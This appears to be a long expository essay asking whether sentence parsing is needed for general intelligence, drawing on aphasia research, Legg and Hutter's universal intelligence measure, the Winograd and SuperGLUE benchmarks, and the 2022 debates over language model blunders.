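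### Where reasoning happens in the brain

Brain imaging provides a second kind of evidence. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a network of brain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that is active whenever people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. The network responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, and more strongly to words than to nonsense words, which suggests that it handles both grammar and meaning. But it is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Those tasks use other areas, some of them right next to the language areas.

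A logic problem in words involves some language, so Kean and colleagues compared easy problems with hard ones whose language was about equally complicated. From "If the block is large, it is not yellow", people easily conclude that a large block is not yellow, but it is harder to see that a yellow block is not large. Any extra brain activity during the harder problems should therefore come from the extra reasoning. The language areas showed little or no extra activity.

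Fedorenko and colleagues argue from this evidence that language is mainly for communication. They add that language can remain largely intact when thinking is impaired, since people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities but close to typical command of words and sentence structure. They also argue that ambiguity supports their view, whereas Chomsky takes it as evidence that language is poorly designed for communication and must serve thought. Someone who says "I saw the man with the telescope" knows who had the telescope. The sentence is ambiguous only to the listener, who can usually work out the meaning from context, so speakers can use shorter sentences.

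Watumull replies directly in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, where he denies that language has a purpose and compares it to art. He argues that language creates thoughts, which people primarily communicate to themselves. His argument relies on aesthetic philosophy and Chomsky's theory of grammar, and it makes patients like S.A. hard to explain, because S.A. plainly has thoughts that he cannot put into sentences.

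By contrast, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, provide experimental evidence that thought involves language. They scanned 18 native users of Japanese Sign Language during wordless picture quizzes. Choosing the missing scene in a story activated language areas more than choosing the missing piece of a picture did, and some of the same areas were active when participants watched signed stories. They conclude that thought and language share three systems.

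But they had decided in advance which quizzes involved "linguistic factors". They counted mental rotation as partly linguistic, for instance, because someone can turn an object by 180 degrees in two steps of 90. Activity in a brain area during a task also doesn't show that the task needs that area. According to *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021), the language network responds when healthy people interpret pictures of events, but S.A. and P.R. could interpret such pictures despite extensive damage to it.

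### Does intelligence need parsing?

These cases are an argument that parsing is not necessary for intelligence. The patients cannot work out from a short sentence who killed whom, but they can calculate, find causes and discover rules, and it would be strange to call someone with those abilities unintelligent.

These patients' cases show only that a mind can be intelligent without grammar. If "AGI" means a system that can do everything a typical adult can, it must be able to parse sentences, whether or not people can reason without parsing. Burnell and colleagues include language comprehension in their test of general ability, so S.A. would lose marks on it, and he should, because he has lost an ability that nearly every adult has.

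Larger groups of patients do worse than these few men. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. On the picture-story task that S.A. did well on, the patients with aphasia earned 35% of the points and the others earned 61%. On matching faces, which takes little reasoning, the patients with aphasia scored 81% and the others 84%. Patients who understood less language also tended to do worse on the stories, though the correlation was only 0.27.

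Baldo and colleagues infer that language supports complex reasoning, but the patients with aphasia had brain injuries that were on average more than four times as large as those of the patients without it. Although the researchers adjusted for injury size, an injury to the language areas can also damage nearby reasoning areas. Also, only five of the 37 patients scored in the significantly impaired range for their age.

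Averages also cannot show that reasoning requires grammar when some people reason well without it. As Adams puts it, a single white raven is enough to disprove that all ravens are black. The small number of patients therefore matters less than it would in most studies, although four of the experiments described here include the same man, S.A., so the evidence depends heavily on him. He is also not typical. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* reports on 17 people with global aphasia, the most severe kind, some of whom had kept almost all their other mental abilities while others had lost most of them.

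Baldo and colleagues suggest that agrammatic patients may still have inner speech. Silent words could well help S.A. keep track of a problem, but someone who cannot parse "The man killed the lion" when he hears it is probably not parsing sentences in his head.

### Learned early, or locked away

All these patients had used language for decades before their injuries, so they may have needed grammar to learn to reason, even if they no longer needed it afterward. Varley and Siegal accepted this possibility in 2000, and Kean and colleagues say that their results don't address how children learn to reason.

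Evidence from people who grew up without language is mixed. Some deaf children whose hearing parents don't know a sign language spend years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. However, Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with a hearing loss and first encountered language at 32. She did well on a number of visual and spatial tasks but poorly on those that required reasoning. It is hard to attribute her difficulties to grammar in particular, because she had also missed three decades of learning from what other people say.

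Even if children need grammar to become good reasoners, that would be a fact about how people acquire intelligence and would not make grammar part of the intelligence they end up with.

Another objection is that the patients may still have their grammar but be unable to access it. S.O. correctly judged 35 of 40 sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, which he could hardly have done with no knowledge of grammar. He also scored only 32 out of 100 on spoken reversible sentences. Guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand attempts, so he may have been picking up some of the grammar and getting it backwards. Adams similarly compares the patients to people with dyslexia, who can see but misread the order of words.

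Adams also describes a 1973 experiment by Andrea Glass, Michael Gazzaniga and David Premack, who taught patients with global aphasia a language of cut-out paper symbols. Most learned to produce and understand strings such as "Andrea stir water" with about 80% accuracy. Three-symbol strings need very little structure, but the experiment suggests that the patients kept some ability to combine symbols.

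This objection is stronger for S.O. than for S.A. and P.R., whose judgments of grammaticality were not significantly better than guessing. Even if the patients' knowledge of grammar is intact, they still show that someone can reason without being able to parse, since parsing means applying that knowledge to sentences. They would not show that someone can reason without the knowledge itself.

### Structure without sentences

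The results with brackets fit the view that hierarchical structure underlies all thought. Chomsky regards recursion as the basis of both arithmetic and language. On his view, the men can still build structures inside structures and have lost only the connection between that ability and words.

Varley and colleagues suggest that language and mathematics may share one mechanism for handling structure, which mathematics can use without going through language. Alternatively, each may have its own. The test scores in their study fit both explanations equally well. Brain imaging mostly favours separate mechanisms, though Hino and colleagues' study is an exception.

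Even a shared mechanism would not make sentence parsing part of intelligence, because intelligence would then depend on handling nested structure, which also occurs outside sentences. Kean and colleagues point out that computer programs and melodies are hierarchical too. The programs an AI writes could therefore be better evidence of this ability than its judgment of a test sentence.

It is unclear how far the patients' results apply to machines. In MIT's *Separating logic and language* (2026), Fedorenko says that language difficulties do not show how smart a person is. That is plausible for people because their brains handle language and reasoning in different places. A language model uses a single network for both, so a parsing failure might reveal more about the model's reasoning than about S.A.'s.

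Another reason parsing matters more for a chatbot than for these patients is that the researchers took great care to avoid relying on words. Fedorenko told Scientific American that instructions for people with such severe aphasia have to be nonverbal, and Varley told Adams that explaining a task could take gestures and drawings. Varley and colleagues also wrote all the sums in digits. If they had asked the men to "subtract thirteen from fifty-nine", the men would have needed grammar to know which number to subtract, and might have correctly worked out 13 − 59 instead.

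A system that receives every task in words has this problem with every request, so it must be able to parse sentences before it can show any other ability. But a program that receives theorems in formal notation could be superhuman at mathematics without being able to parse an English sentence.

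## Universal intelligence, a definition that mentions no human task

A chatbot has to parse sentences because people give it tasks in words. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a definition of intelligence that doesn't require anyone to explain a task. It condenses informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

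The agent can be a person, a dog or a program, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent has to work out the rules from the rewards. For example, an agent might have to guess how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, it should notice this and change its guess.

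Legg and Hutter considered using language to tell the agent its goal, but deliberately left it out because they decided that a good command of language was "too strong an assumption". Explanations don't work very well on dogs and cats, for example, but both can learn from treats.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

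In words, take every environment, multiply the agent's expected reward there by a weight that is smaller for more complex environments, and add up the results. The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
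- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, averaged over any chance events. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, a single number, although some researchers deny that intelligence has a single scale.

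The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a very long string can have low complexity. A string of a trillion zeros does, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost always have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits will reproduce them.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, but it gives 58 for $k = 5$. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

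*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit. The weights must shrink for the infinite sum to converge, but many other weightings also achieve this, and a complex environment can matter a great deal to those who live in it.

### What it costs to fail at English

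Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An agent that earns the full reward of 1 in an environment of complexity 10 adds $2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth, to its score. The same reward in an environment of complexity 40 adds $2^{-40}$, less than a trillionth. The simpler environment therefore counts $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as much.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter point out that it would score lower than a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

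English is much more complex than chess. A program describing an environment that tests English must include a vocabulary and a grammar. Suppose 1,000 bits were enough for both. That is a generous assumption, because people can in effect compress English to about one bit per letter, according to Legg and Hutter, and 1,000 letters would not hold even a basic vocabulary. The environment's weight would then be $2^{-1000}$, which has 301 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. There are many possible tests of English, but the program for each must include English, so their combined weight is still tiny and failing all of them would barely lower an agent's score.

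Nested structure takes far less code to describe. A few lines can define an environment that rewards an agent for closing brackets in the right order. An agent that could not handle nesting would lose much more of its score than one that could not read the telescope sentence.

Many other skills that people find easy have the same problem as English, because they depend on human bodies and surroundings that take a long program to describe. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

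### Would a high scorer learn English anyway?

To get a high score, an agent must find patterns in environments it has never seen, and language is full of patterns. Such an agent would probably learn to parse English if it spent years among English speakers and its rewards depended on understanding them.

The theory partly supports this. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, initially gives simpler hypotheses more probability, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter say that it eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can.

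Under this definition, an agent therefore scores much higher for being able to learn a language than for already knowing one. François Chollet later based a definition of intelligence on how efficiently a system learns. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say that AIXI should be compared with a model's design and training method, rather than with the trained model. On this view, o3's mistakes with the glarts matter only as evidence about how well its training method learns. They are some evidence because o3 had seen an enormous amount of English, but the same mistakes would be no evidence if the system had never seen any.

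However, a high score does not guarantee that an agent can learn English. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an agent that looks up AIXI's first $k$ moves in a table and then repeats one action forever. Because they give later rewards less weight, this agent's score can be made arbitrarily close to AIXI's by choosing a large enough $k$. Yet it would never learn a language that takes more than $k$ steps to learn. Legg and Hutter accept an agent that is secretly a giant table, provided it performs well in many environments, but this one would stop performing well where learning takes a long time. It is reasonable to expect a realistic system with a high score to learn English, but this does not follow from the formula.

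### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so measuring Kolmogorov complexity requires first choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program (technically, a universal Turing machine). Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog to environments built on logical rules.

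Switching reference machines adds at most a constant to each program's length, because any reference machine can imitate any other by first running an interpreter. That constant is small relative to very long programs, but it can still change the weights enormously. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$. On a machine with English built in, the 1,000 bits that English required above could disappear.

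Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different machine could change which of two agents is more intelligent, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike proved how large the effect can be. For any margin $\varepsilon$ greater than zero, however small:

1. Take AIXI as designed for any one reference machine. There is another machine on which this agent scores at most $\varepsilon$, although the highest possible score is at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
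2. Take any agent that a computer could run. There is a machine on which its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible.

(Strictly, the theorems concern "universal mixtures", which are weighted averages that include every computable environment. Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing the weights.)

The first result has a short proof. It uses an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, but the maximum reward forever after any other first action. This environment gets a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$, and all the others share the remaining $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. The second result uses an environment that permanently cuts off all reward as soon as an agent departs from a chosen pattern of behaviour. The pattern can be anything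 a computer could follow, even doing nothing, as Leike and Hutter note.

Someone could use the same method to give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the agent must say who had the telescope. Parsing would then be almost all of intelligence. With other weights, an agent that ignored language completely could score near the top. The definition therefore still depends on which tasks count, but the choice of reference machine now settles that, which makes it easier to overlook. Majumdar proved the same dependence on tasks and weights for definitions of AGI in general.

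Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to accept only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine, and be imitated by it, with short interpreters. But someone must first decide which machine is ordinary, and the test may still admit bad machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine that makes AIXI stick to a fixed pattern of behaviour, unless it expects a reward below about 0.001, needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. For the ordinary machine to imitate this one, the interpreter has to describe the pattern, but the description can be very short, such as "do nothing".

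Legg and Veness suggest that very powerful agents would score well on any machine if they could practise on sample environments before the test. AIXI could then learn to avoid the rigged first move, and agents could learn English on a machine that favoured English. But the choice of machine would still determine what they practised.

Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally and that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They also mention restricting the environments to tasks of "current and future human interest". That restriction would include English again, but it would also make the definition depend on human tasks.

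### Attempts to turn it into a test

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them.

Legg and Veness therefore estimated the score by sampling. They used BF, a programming language with only eight commands, as the reference machine, and added a command for randomness. They generated random programs, treated each as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards:

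$$\text{estimated score} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled programs, $R_1$ is the total reward the agent earned in one run of the first program, $R_2$ its total reward in one run of the second, and so on. The formula no longer includes the weights because short programs already turn up more often in a random sample. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long.

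They ran most agents on 10,000 samples. An agent that acted at random scored zero, and in the longest trials the others ranked in the expected order, with an approximation of AIXI scoring highest. Small changes to BF made little difference, which is mildly encouraging, but they tried only one basic machine. Their environments were also tiny programs. Programs of 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to them, and no program of that length could contain English.

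In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test for people, animals and machines, intended to adapt to whoever was taking it and become more accurate the longer it ran. Legg and Veness report that in experiments with a simplified version, people did no better than Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm. They suspect that the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". A test with nothing familiar to people can easily leave out most of what makes them look intelligent.

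More recently, Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, did almost the opposite and used a language model as the reference machine. The test asks for the next five terms of a sequence, such as one beginning "William I, William II, Henry I". The "program" is a hint in ordinary words, and the difficulty of a question, in bits, is

$$\min_{p}\left\{c(p \mid x) + \log_2 \tau\right\}$$

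where $x$ is the visible part of the sequence, $p$ is a hint that leads the reference model to the right continuation, $c(p \mid x)$ measures how improbable the model finds the words of the hint after seeing the sequence, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processes along the way. "The kings and queens of England" is a cheap hint for a language model. In BF, a program would have to spell out every name.

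Hernández-Orallo gave the test to 12 models. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, 51 questions passed all the checks, and the models did worse as the difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but its estimated success rate fell below a third at about 190 bits. The hardest question was rated at 380 bits.

The reference machine still affected the ranking. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that one-third point at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 94. With Microsoft's Phi-4, Haiku reached it at 97 and Flash-Lite at 125. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with both. Part of the change may come from the questions, since only 38 passed the checks with Phi-4.

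Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test favours English and Western culture, and suggests using other reference models for other languages. This choice of tasks is at least explicit. An agent that knew no English would do badly on this test, but its score on the one Legg and Veness built would not suffer.

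## Winograd sentences, SuperGLUE and the first claims of superhuman language ability

Legg and Hutter left language out of their definition of intelligence because they thought it was too much to assume. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque did nearly the reverse and proposed a test made only of short English sentences that any adult can read without effort. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Levesque's model was an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis:

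> The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.

Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". Both versions have the same structure, so grammar alone cannot explain the difference. A reader has to know that fearing violence is a reason to refuse a permit, and that advocating violence is a reason to be refused one. Levesque argued that a machine would need this kind of common sense too.

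Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, and he ruled out pairs with an obvious shortcut. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", "they" can only mean the women. A sentence in which either a racecar or a school bus "was going so fast" is too easy because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" should get only half right. People get about 95% right. He thought this was a better test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because it would be easy to mark and hard to cheat.

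Good schemas were difficult to write. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the 150 or so in the public collection, at about three an hour. One difficulty is that a schema is easy for people only when the wording is right, because they rely on a sentence's form as well as on common sense. If the example is reworded as "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", readers generally think the demonstrators feared violence, although that makes less sense.

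### From guessing to 90 percent

The challenge ran as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016. In a qualifying round before the true schemas, six systems had to interpret pronouns in 60 passages from existing texts. The best system got 35 right, or 58%. If each pronoun had two possible meanings and all six systems had guessed at random, the chance that at least one would do as well would have been slightly better than even.

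Within three years, AI systems had largely solved the test. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original sentences, 57.1%, to 2018. Kocijan's system scored 72.5% in May 2019, and another team's scored 90.1% that November. The 2019 systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on sentences like those in the test.

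Kocijan and colleagues accept that the models passed but deny that the models had acquired common sense. They cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which attributed the models' high scores to lax marking, shortcuts left in the sentences, and training text that supplied the necessary knowledge. When Elazar's team corrected for these problems, the scores dropped significantly.

Some of the shortcuts are easy to see. In one sentence, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs, not trees, so word association gives the answer. An earlier study found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. But a model that got those 37 right and guessed the others would score only about 57%, so the models must have learned something else, whether subtler shortcuts or some common sense. The complaint about training text is also hard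 to assess. The scores mean little if the text contained the test questions. But if the models only learned from it that officials refuse permits when they fear trouble, they learned that by reading, much as people learn many things.

### SuperGLUE

Pronoun resolution was one of nine language tasks in GLUE, which gave each system a single overall score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best system had reached 88.4 on GLUE by July 2019, against 87.1 for people. The paper therefore introduces eight harder tasks, meant to be beyond the systems of the day but solvable by most college-educated English speakers.

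For each task, the table compares people's score with the highest score among the five leading systems in 2023. The scores come from *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023). NLU stands for natural language understanding.

| Task | What the system has to do | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 |
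| CB | Decide whether a text commits its speaker to a claim | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark proposed answers about a paragraph true or false | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using a news story | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts | 80.0 | 77.7 |
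| WSC | Say whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100.0 | 98.6 |

SuperGLUE's overall score is a plain average of its task scores, because Wang and colleagues knew of no fair way to weight the tasks. By early January 2021, two systems had passed the human average of 89.8. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2, and a combination of Microsoft's DeBERTa models scored 90.3.

The average score hid some weaknesses. Even in 2023, people were ahead on pronouns, word meanings and everyday causes, so none of the five leading systems would have passed if they had been required to match people on every task. But some of these gaps are too small to mean much. The perfect human score on COPA comes from only 100 questions, and people whose true accuracy was 99% would have more than a one-in-three chance of getting all 100 right.

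These systems were also specialists, trained on examples of each task, including more than 9,000 for BoolQ. ChatGPT, tested in early 2023 without such training, scored only 58.0 on COPA, where guessing would give 50. Yet the field had come to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as a general marker of progress in understanding language, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The first systems to get "superhuman" scores for language understanding were therefore closer to AlphaGo, which could only play Go, than to a person who reads well.

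### The people behind the human score

For half of the eight tasks, the SuperGLUE team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, at $23.75 an hour. The workers received written guidelines and 30 practice examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker could continue. Five of them answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The workers answered a sample of about 100 questions per task, while the systems answered the whole test, which had 3,245 questions for BoolQ.

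The human scores for the other four tasks came from earlier papers, which used quite different methods. For ReCoRD, 2,257 crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Four native speakers voted on the answers for MultiRC, and nobody reported their pay. The WiC score is an average of individual results instead of a vote. The WiC annotators were not dictionary experts and had no list of each word's possible meanings.

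Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made some people careless, which would have lowered the human scores that machines had to beat. But some of the methods would have raised those scores, since a vote among five workers who have passed a screening test should beat a typical adult working alone. "Human performance" on SuperGLUE therefore combines results from several comparison groups, none of which clearly represents typical adults or experts.

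The answer keys also contained errors. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but "yes" is the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. For a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader loses points on such questions, while a system trained on thousands of answers from the same source can learn the patterns in those answers. In CB, for instance, a claim that follows "I don't think" usually has the official answer "false", even where the speaker's words leave open whether the claim is true.

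A study of GLUE by Nangia and Bowman gives better evidence that this matters. When they kept only the questions on which all five human annotators agreed, the gap between people and systems widened by more than three points on average. Some widening is unsurprising, since choosing questions by human agreement favours people. But on some tasks the systems also did worse on these clear questions than on the full set, which suggests that they had gained points on the unclear ones.

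In a test that bears directly on parsing, BART and T5, two models of the period, translated ordinary sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning very accurately. Their accuracy fell almost to zero when the sentences were structurally more complex than those in their training. Both models are long obsolete, but their results show that a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on new structures.

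Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, and that the same flaws prevent anyone from claiming that people were still better.

### The 2022 argument about blunders

Meanwhile, critics were testing language models with single questions that any adult could answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, often working with Davis, collected the failures. Given two trophies on a table and one more, OpenAI's GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus took such errors as evidence that these models could predict words but lacked an internal model of the world.

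In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave the same prompts to a new version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. He credited it with four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He concluded that a bigger model usually fixes such mistakes within a year or two.

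Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could have found improvement but not deterioration. When they reran their whole collection of about 80 prompts, the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. The original GPT-3 had correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but the new one answered five. Eighty prompts are too few to rule out a larger improvement, but the retest shows that Alexander's sample exaggerated the progress.

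Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, argued that later models would fix particular prompts while the general weakness remained. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, replied that each model solved a larger share of problems than the last, and that Marcus had not named a kind of reasoning problem that models would remain unable to solve. Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against 63% for GPT-3. Nobody would infer from that score that the child lacked some essential mechanism. One child is hardly a sample, but the critics had not measured how people do on their prompts, which leaves a gap in their case.

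In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that he regarded the failures as evidence and had never called them proof. He estimated an 80% chance that AI would need to manipulate symbols explicitly, as older logic programs do.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker separated the question of whether human language works like GPT-3 from the engineering question of whether larger models would stop blundering. He thought the blunders were evidence that human language works differently, as was GPT-3's need for half a trillion words of training when children speak fairly well after three years. This argument could hold even if machines came to use language perfectly, just as an aeroplane can fly without working like a bird. Pinker also doubted that larger models would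 stop blundering. Even if they did, he thought this would not bring them closer to "general intelligence", which he considered a meaningless concept.

Aaronson was more impressed by what GPT-3 could do but left open how far larger models would get. He expected the decade to show whether they could reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves or produce original mathematical proofs. AI systems have since produced such proofs, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations.

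Most of the old mistakes disappeared. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. In the comments, one reader suspected that OpenAI had put the questions into the training data. Another had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is reassuring, but so few questions make a weak test.

### How the bet came out

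Alexander's $100 bet was with a commenter called Vitor, not with Marcus, and it was about image generation. As Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, an image generator had until June 2025 to draw at least three of five scenes correctly, with ten attempts at each.

The scenes were partly a test of parsing. One was an astronaut "holding a fox wearing lipstick", and as with the man and the telescope, an artist has to know which noun "wearing lipstick" describes. In June 2022 the best available model put the lipstick on the astronaut, where it is more plausible, and got none of the five scenes right. Alexander declared victory that September, but professional graders accepted only one scene then and two in January 2024. In June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five correctly, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won.

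In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that success on five well-known prompts showed a general ability to build scenes from their parts. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other characters, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander admitted that GPT-4o also failed when he asked for a more crowded scene. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

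The outcome of the bet therefore refuted Vitor's view that these errors revealed a barrier that would remain in 2025. It could not settle whether the ability was general, because the terms did not cover that.

### Moving goalposts

Alexander complained in 2022 that critics repeatedly say some task requires true intelligence, then choose another task once a larger model does the first. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes a similar complaint and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss an ability as mechanical once a machine has it.

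A test can turn out to measure less than people thought. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to get bored with chess and decide to write poetry instead. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could not play checkers. Anyone who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence was correcting a mistake about what chess ability shows.

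One way to tell whether a doubt about a test is a correction or an excuse is to check whether it was raised before a machine passed the test. At least two doubts about Winograd schemas were. In February 2011, when no system could do the schemas, Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" to solve them without solving the problem of understanding. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's creators whether a system's success would by itself convince them that it was intelligent.

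A doubt raised early can still be wrong, so its timing matters less than whether anyone can show that the model used a shortcut. If removing the shortcut makes the model's score collapse but not people's scores, the original test measured less than it seemed to. The work on Winograd sentences and GLUE provides such evidence. A critic who can only point to a harder task has changed the standard for success.

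Marcus's stage is a borderline case because it tests the same ability as Alexander's scenes but has more parts to keep track of, and Marcus did not report how often people draw it correctly. A replacement test should be about as easy for people as the original. This also matters for benchmarks with successive versions, such as ARC-AGI.

Critics can also say in advance what would prove them wrong. In 2022 Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was "just bigger" than GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. He named a specific ability, but the condition about size would let him discount a successful model if it differed from GPT-3 in anything besides size.

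Failures need the same scrutiny as successes, because a model's failure on a prompt can also reveal less about its ability than the prompt's author thinks. Marcus faulted GPT-2 for continuing "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", since people in New Jersey mostly speak English. The newer GPT-3 also chose Spanish, and Alexander defended that choice, arguing that Americans don't tell each other, in English, that they are fluent in English. When he asked GPT-3 for the likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, it answered English.

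## ARC-AGI, a benchmark made of tasks people find easy

The first systems to beat the human average on SuperGLUE had trained on examples of each task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that scores obtained this way are poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so they can probably learn many other things, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from the intelligence of its programmers.

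Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. His full formula averages over many tasks and many ways of teaching them, but for a single task it comes down to roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \propto \text{skill reached} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

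Priors are what the system already knew that helps with the task, and experience is what it learned from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the practice covered. If a system has seen all the questions in advance, the difficulty is zero and it gets no credit.

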